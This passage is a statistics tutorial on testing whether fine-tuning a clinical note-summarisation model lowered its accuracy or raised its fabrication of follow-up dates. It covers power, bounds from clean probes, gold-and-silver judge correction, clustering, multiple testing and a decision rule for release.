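### What changes when the model is tuned instead of compressed

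Compressing a model should not change its answers, so any reliable fall in accuracy is a fault. Fine-tuning is meant to change the answers, and a clinic might accept slightly lower accuracy in exchange for a much cheaper prompt. The clinic therefore needs to decide how large a fall it would tolerate, as well as test whether accuracy fell.

The overall test can also miss a loss if the model improves elsewhere. A tuned model might read more abbreviations correctly but invent more follow-up dates, leaving *b* and *c* equal. Jerry Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, ran into this problem when testing fine-tuned models for unsafe behaviour. In a preliminary run, an overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change, although two of the seven changed clearly. The clinic should run the test separately for each field and again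 for fabrication alone, counting in *b* the notes where only the tuned model fabricated something.

Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping test items whose results are unlikely to change, which they identify by running the base model ten times with some randomness. On one large benchmark, this removed almost half the questions but kept 86% to 89% of those whose results changed after compression. Dropping items is risky here because tuning can teach a model a new habit, whereas compression behaves somewhat like random noise. The tuned model may now get wrong exactly the kind of note that the base model gets right ten times out of ten, so the clinic should keep all 400.

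### How many notes the test needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a fall that really exists. Rearranging Kübler and colleagues' formula for power gives the number of notes required:

N ≈ (z_α + z_β)² · f / δ²

δ is the fall to detect, and *f* is the share of notes whose result changes. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 0.842, so the square of their sum is about 6.2. In the clinic's comparison, *f* is 52/400, or 13%.

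| Fall to detect | Notes needed if 13% of results change | Notes needed if 30% change |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 500 | 1,160 |
| 2 points | 2,000 | 4,640 |

Detecting a fall half as large requires four times as many notes. With 400 notes, the clinic has about a 72% chance of detecting a 4-point fall, so a test that finds no fall is only modestly reassuring.

The second column matters because tuning may change more answers than compression does. Most of the compressed 8-billion-parameter models changed 4% to 13% of results. Rerunning the same model with no intended change still altered 1.3% to 2.8%, because rounding errors differ between runs and machines. The clinic can measure this background variation by running its base model twice on the 400 notes. Jerry Kaplan calls this a null test. It should show no difference beyond chance, and if losses clearly outnumber gains, something is wrong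 with the test setup.

### What zero fabrications can show

Rare errors need a different calculation. Suppose the tuned model fabricates nothing in 100 probes with a missing follow-up date. If its true fabrication rate were *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent probes would be (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *r* gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

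| Independent probes | Fabrications | Upper 95% bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 11.3% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 4.7% |
| 400 | 0 | 0.7% |

Even if 100 probes all come back clean, the true fabrication rate could still be near 3%. The clinic would need about 300 clean probes to rule out a rate above 1%.

The bound applies only to inputs like the probes. If 18% of real notes lack a follow-up date, a 3% fabrication rate on those notes means an invented date in about 0.5% of all summaries, or roughly one a day at 200 notes a day. The probes must also be independent. A hundred probes made by editing each of 25 notes four ways may provide little more information than 25 probes from separate notes.

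### Correcting a large silver-scored sample with a small gold one

A judge model could score both models' summaries of 4,000 further notes from the clinic's logs. These silver scores would make the estimate very precise, but any bias in the judge would shift it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a large sample like this with a small gold one. For the average of some quantity, their estimate is

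θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ)

The first term is the average silver score *f* over the *N* notes without gold labels. The second is the judge's average error on the *n* notes that also have a gold score *Y*. Subtracting this error removes the judge's bias from the estimate, even if the judge is inaccurate.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, adapt this method to the difference between two systems. For the clinic, each note scores +1 if only the base model was right, −1 if only the tuned model was right and 0 otherwise, so the average is the fall in accuracy. Their estimate can be written as

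δ̂ = d_gold + λ · (j_all − j_gold)

- d_gold is the fall on the 400 gold notes, according to the clinicians' labels.
- j_gold is the fall on those same notes, according to the judge.
- j_all is the fall on the 4,000 other notes, according to the judge.
- λ is a weight that depends on how closely the judge's differences track the gold ones. The best value is Cov(d, j) / [(1 + n/N) Var(j)].

Suppose clinicians find a fall of 4.0 points on the gold notes, while the judge's ratings show a fall of 2.0 points on the same notes and 2.5 points on the 4,000 others. Suppose also that the gold and silver differences have equal variance and a correlation of 0.7. Then λ is 0.7/1.1, or 0.64, and the estimated fall is 4.0 + 0.64 × 0.5, or 4.3 points.

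| Evidence | Estimated fall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 400 gold notes | 4.0 points | 0.5 to 7.5 |
| 4,000 silver-scored notes | 2.5 points | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both combined | 4.3 points | 1.7 to 6.9 |

The silver interval is the narrowest, but it reflects only sampling error, not the judge's bias. In Gao and colleagues' tests on machine translation, intervals from one automatic metric alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. The combined intervals stayed close to 95% and were narrower than those from human scores alone.

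Jerry Kaplan argues that a judge's bias matters less in a before-and-after comparison, because it cancels if the judge has the same blind spots for both models. That may not hold for the clinic, because its tuned model imitates the silver labeller's style and the judge might find errors harder to spot in that style. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge's bias can vary so much between models that it reverses their ranking. Correcting with gold labels avoids the assumption that the bias cancels.

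### When silver scores help little

Having many silver scores reduces the number of gold labels needed by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation between the gold and silver differences. A correlation of 0.7 would reduce it by up to about half. At that correlation, the 4,000 silver scores in the example above would make the 400 gold notes as informative as about 720. At a correlation of 0.3, the reduction is at most 9%, and the interval hardly changes. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) suggests that the correction is worthwhile when the squared correlation is at least 0.4, and that a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use.

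High agreement doesn't guarantee a useful correlation, because much of the agreement may be due to chance, as discussed earlier with kappa. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people's preferences between chatbot answers 68% of the time, but the correlation was only 0.18. A correlation that low would save about 3% of the labels.

Dorner and colleagues also proved a limit for scoring a single model as right or wrong. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it scores, no unbiased method can more than double the effective number of gold labels. The gains in their experiments mostly stayed below that limit, except when strong models judged a much weaker one. The proof assumes that judging is about as hard as doing the task. Checking a date against a note may be easier than writing the summary, so the clinic could gain more. It can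 find out by measuring the correlation on its 400 notes.

The method has several other requirements:

- **The gold notes must be a random sample of the same kind of notes.** *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on these methods assumes that earlier results don't influence which items people label. If the clinic sent only suspicious summaries to clinicians, the simple correction would be wrong.
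- **The gold sample can't be tiny.** Arawjo's software refuses to run with fewer than 15 human labels, and the formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) become noticeably less accurate below 20. The clinic has enough overall, but if template D accounts for 2% of the held-out notes, it has only eight of them.
- **The weight has to suit the judge.** According to *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024), an interval with a well-chosen λ can always be at least as narrow as the gold-only one. That guarantee is for large samples. With few labels, Gao and colleagues found that the standard test could raise too many false alarms, and they recommend a permutation test instead.

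A team that runs an ordinary significance test on silver scores without the correction risks a false positive, even if its judge agrees well with people. In Arawjo's simulations, this risk was highest at "almost perfect" agreement for many numeric agreement measures.

### Related notes and shared templates

The coin-toss calculation assumes that each result is a separate piece of evidence. Several notes about one patient, or one note in four templates, are not. Miller handles such groups with a clustered standard error. If *d* is the score difference on one output and d̄ is the average difference, then

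SE = (1/n) √[ Σ_groups ( Σ_outputs (d − d̄) )² ]

The clustered standard error adds up the errors within each group before squaring the total, so the confidence interval widens when outputs in a group err in the same direction. For one model's average score on DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

Suppose the clinic puts 100 notes into all four templates and gets 400 outputs from each model. The tuned model does worse on nine notes and better on four, with the same result under every template. The p-value is 0.004 if the clinic counts outputs (36 losses and 16 gains), but 0.13 if it counts notes. The clinic should count notes, because the other 300 outputs repeat the same results and add no evidence.

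When results differ between templates, the clinic can average each model's score for a note over the four templates and run a permutation test. The test takes the difference between the models for each note, reverses the sign of about half of these differences at random, and recomputes the average difference. It repeats this thousands of times and counts how often the recomputed average shows a drop at least as large as the real one. Kübler and colleagues use this method when a model answers the same question several times.

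Neither method shows how the model would handle a fifth template. Four templates are too few to represent all possible wordings, so the clinic should report results for each template separately and limit its conclusions to the four it tested.

### Repeated tests and several metrics

The clinic should use the 400 notes only once, because adjusting the training and testing again gives a bad model another chance to look acceptable. With 72% power, the test misses a model that is 4 points worse 28% of the time. If four equally bad versions had independent results, the test would miss at least one of them nearly three quarters of the time. The true figure is lower because the versions share the same notes, but the version that passes will still tend to be a lucky one. A retrained model needs new gold notes, or a part of the 400 that the clinic has set aside and not looked at.

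Testing several metrics causes the opposite problem, because each test adds a chance of a false alarm. Four independent tests at the 5% level raise at least one false alarm 19% of the time when nothing has changed. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, offers Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. If the clinic's p-values were 0.004 for fabrication, 0.018 for accuracy, 0.20 and 0.60, only the change in fabrication would be significant, because 0.018 is above 0.05/3, or about 0.0167.

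For a release decision, such a correction can reduce safety because it makes real damage harder to establish. The clinic can avoid this by requiring evidence that the model is acceptable on every metric. It sets a margin, the largest fall it will tolerate, for each metric and releases the model only if the one-sided 95% upper bound on every fall is below its margin. This rule needs no correction, because a model must pass every metric's test to be released, and one whose true fall exceeds the margin on any metric has at most about a 5% chance of passing that metric's test. However, a good model will be rejected more often.

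### Variation between training runs

The paired test accounts for chance in which notes the clinic sampled, but not for chance in training. Changing the order of the examples or LoRA's random starting values can produce a different model from the same data. If five runs scored 74%, 75%, 76%, 78% and 79%, the average fall from 80% would be 3.6 points, but the best run alone would show a fall of only 1 point.

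The clinic should test the specific checkpoint it is considering for release. To find out whether the training data or settings are at fault, it should train at least three versions of each configuration and compare their average results.

Sampling adds noise if the finished system uses a temperature above zero. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make the test more stable, because that changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variance. It is better to generate several summaries per note at the temperature the finished system will use, average their scores, and count each note as one item.

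### Errors in the gold labels

Random errors in the gold labels usually shrink the measured difference. If 5% of the labels are wrong and neither model reproduces the wrong values, both are marked wrong on those notes, and a true fall of 4 points is measured as about 3.8.

Gold-label errors that favour one model are more serious. If clinicians made the gold labels by correcting the silver labeller's drafts, they may have missed some of its mistakes. The tuned model learned from the same labeller, so it would be marked correct for repeating them. Dorner and colleagues' ranking result applies here too, since it covers any imperfect source of labels, including people.

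A second clinician can check the labels by rereading only 114 of the 400 notes, the 52 on which one model was right and the 62 on which both were wrong. On the other notes, both summaries match the gold label, so correcting an error in that label would change both models' scores equally. The clinician should see the two summaries in random order, without knowing which model wrote which.

The result can depend on very few labels. If the review found that four of the 34 losses were really gains, there would be 30 losses and 22 gains, the fall would shrink to 2 points, and the p-value would rise to 0.17.

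### Training on gold labels, silver labels and both

If accuracy has fallen, the cause may be the labels or tuning itself. Directly comparing the clinic's gold and silver examples can't show which. After setting aside 100 gold examples for validation, the clinic has 100 gold and 800 silver examples for training, so the two sets differ in size and in their notes as well as in who wrote the labels.

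The clinic can separate these effects by running the labeller on the 100 gold training notes, so that each note has both gold and silver labels. It then trains four configurations with the same settings and scores them on the gold test labels, because silver test labels would favour the models trained on silver.

| Configuration | Notes | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Small gold | 100 | Gold |
| Small silver | The same 100 | Silver |
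| Full silver | All 900 | Silver |
| Mixed | All 900 | Gold for 100, silver for 800 |

Small gold and small silver differ only in their labels, so any reliable gap between them comes from the labels. Mixed and full silver also differ only in the labels on those 100 notes, so comparing them shows what the existing gold labels add to a large silver set. The gap between small and full silver could come from the greater variety in 900 notes, from having about nine times as many updates at two epochs, or from both.

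The pattern of results suggests what to repair. If small silver does worse than small gold, and full silver is worse still, the model is probably learning a repeated error from the silver labels, and adding more of them will not help. If small gold also falls below the base model, the silver labels can't be the only cause, and the clinic should check its settings and targets. If full silver beats small gold, the number of examples matters more than the remaining labelling errors. Running each configuration three times takes 12 training runs, which is feasible with LoRA. With a test set of 400 notes, these comparisons can find large effects but will still have trouble ranking similar configurations.

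### A rule for releasing, retraining or reverting

The clinic should write down its decision rule before it opens the test set. A reasonable rule is to keep using the base model, with its prompt and schema, unless the tuned model performs better on that set.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Every upper bound is below its margin | Release the tuned model and keep auditing a random sample of its summaries |
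| A bound exceeds its margin, but the paired test shows no reliable harm | Keep the base model and label more notes |
| The paired test or the probes show harm with a cause the clinic can repair | Repair the data or settings, retrain, and test on new gold notes |
| They show harm without a clear cause, or a retrained model fails again | Revert to the base model and stop tuning |

The margins are clinical decisions. Suppose the clinic allows a 3-point fall in accuracy and a fabrication rate of 3% on probes with a missing fact. With 400 notes and 13% of results changing, the upper bound on the fall is about 3 points above the estimate, so the tuned model has to score at least as well as the base model to pass. That is fair, because the tuned model took months of work and would replace one that already worked. On 100 probes, the tuned model would pass with no fabrications but fail with one.

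The clinic's tuned model fails. Its score fell by an estimated 4 points, with an upper bound of about 7, and the paired test makes chance an unlikely explanation. The clinic should next read the 34 summaries that only the base model got right. If 20 of them contain an invented follow-up date, it should correct the targets for notes that have no follow-up date and retrain. If the 34 have nothing in common and the small gold runs also fell, it should keep the base model.
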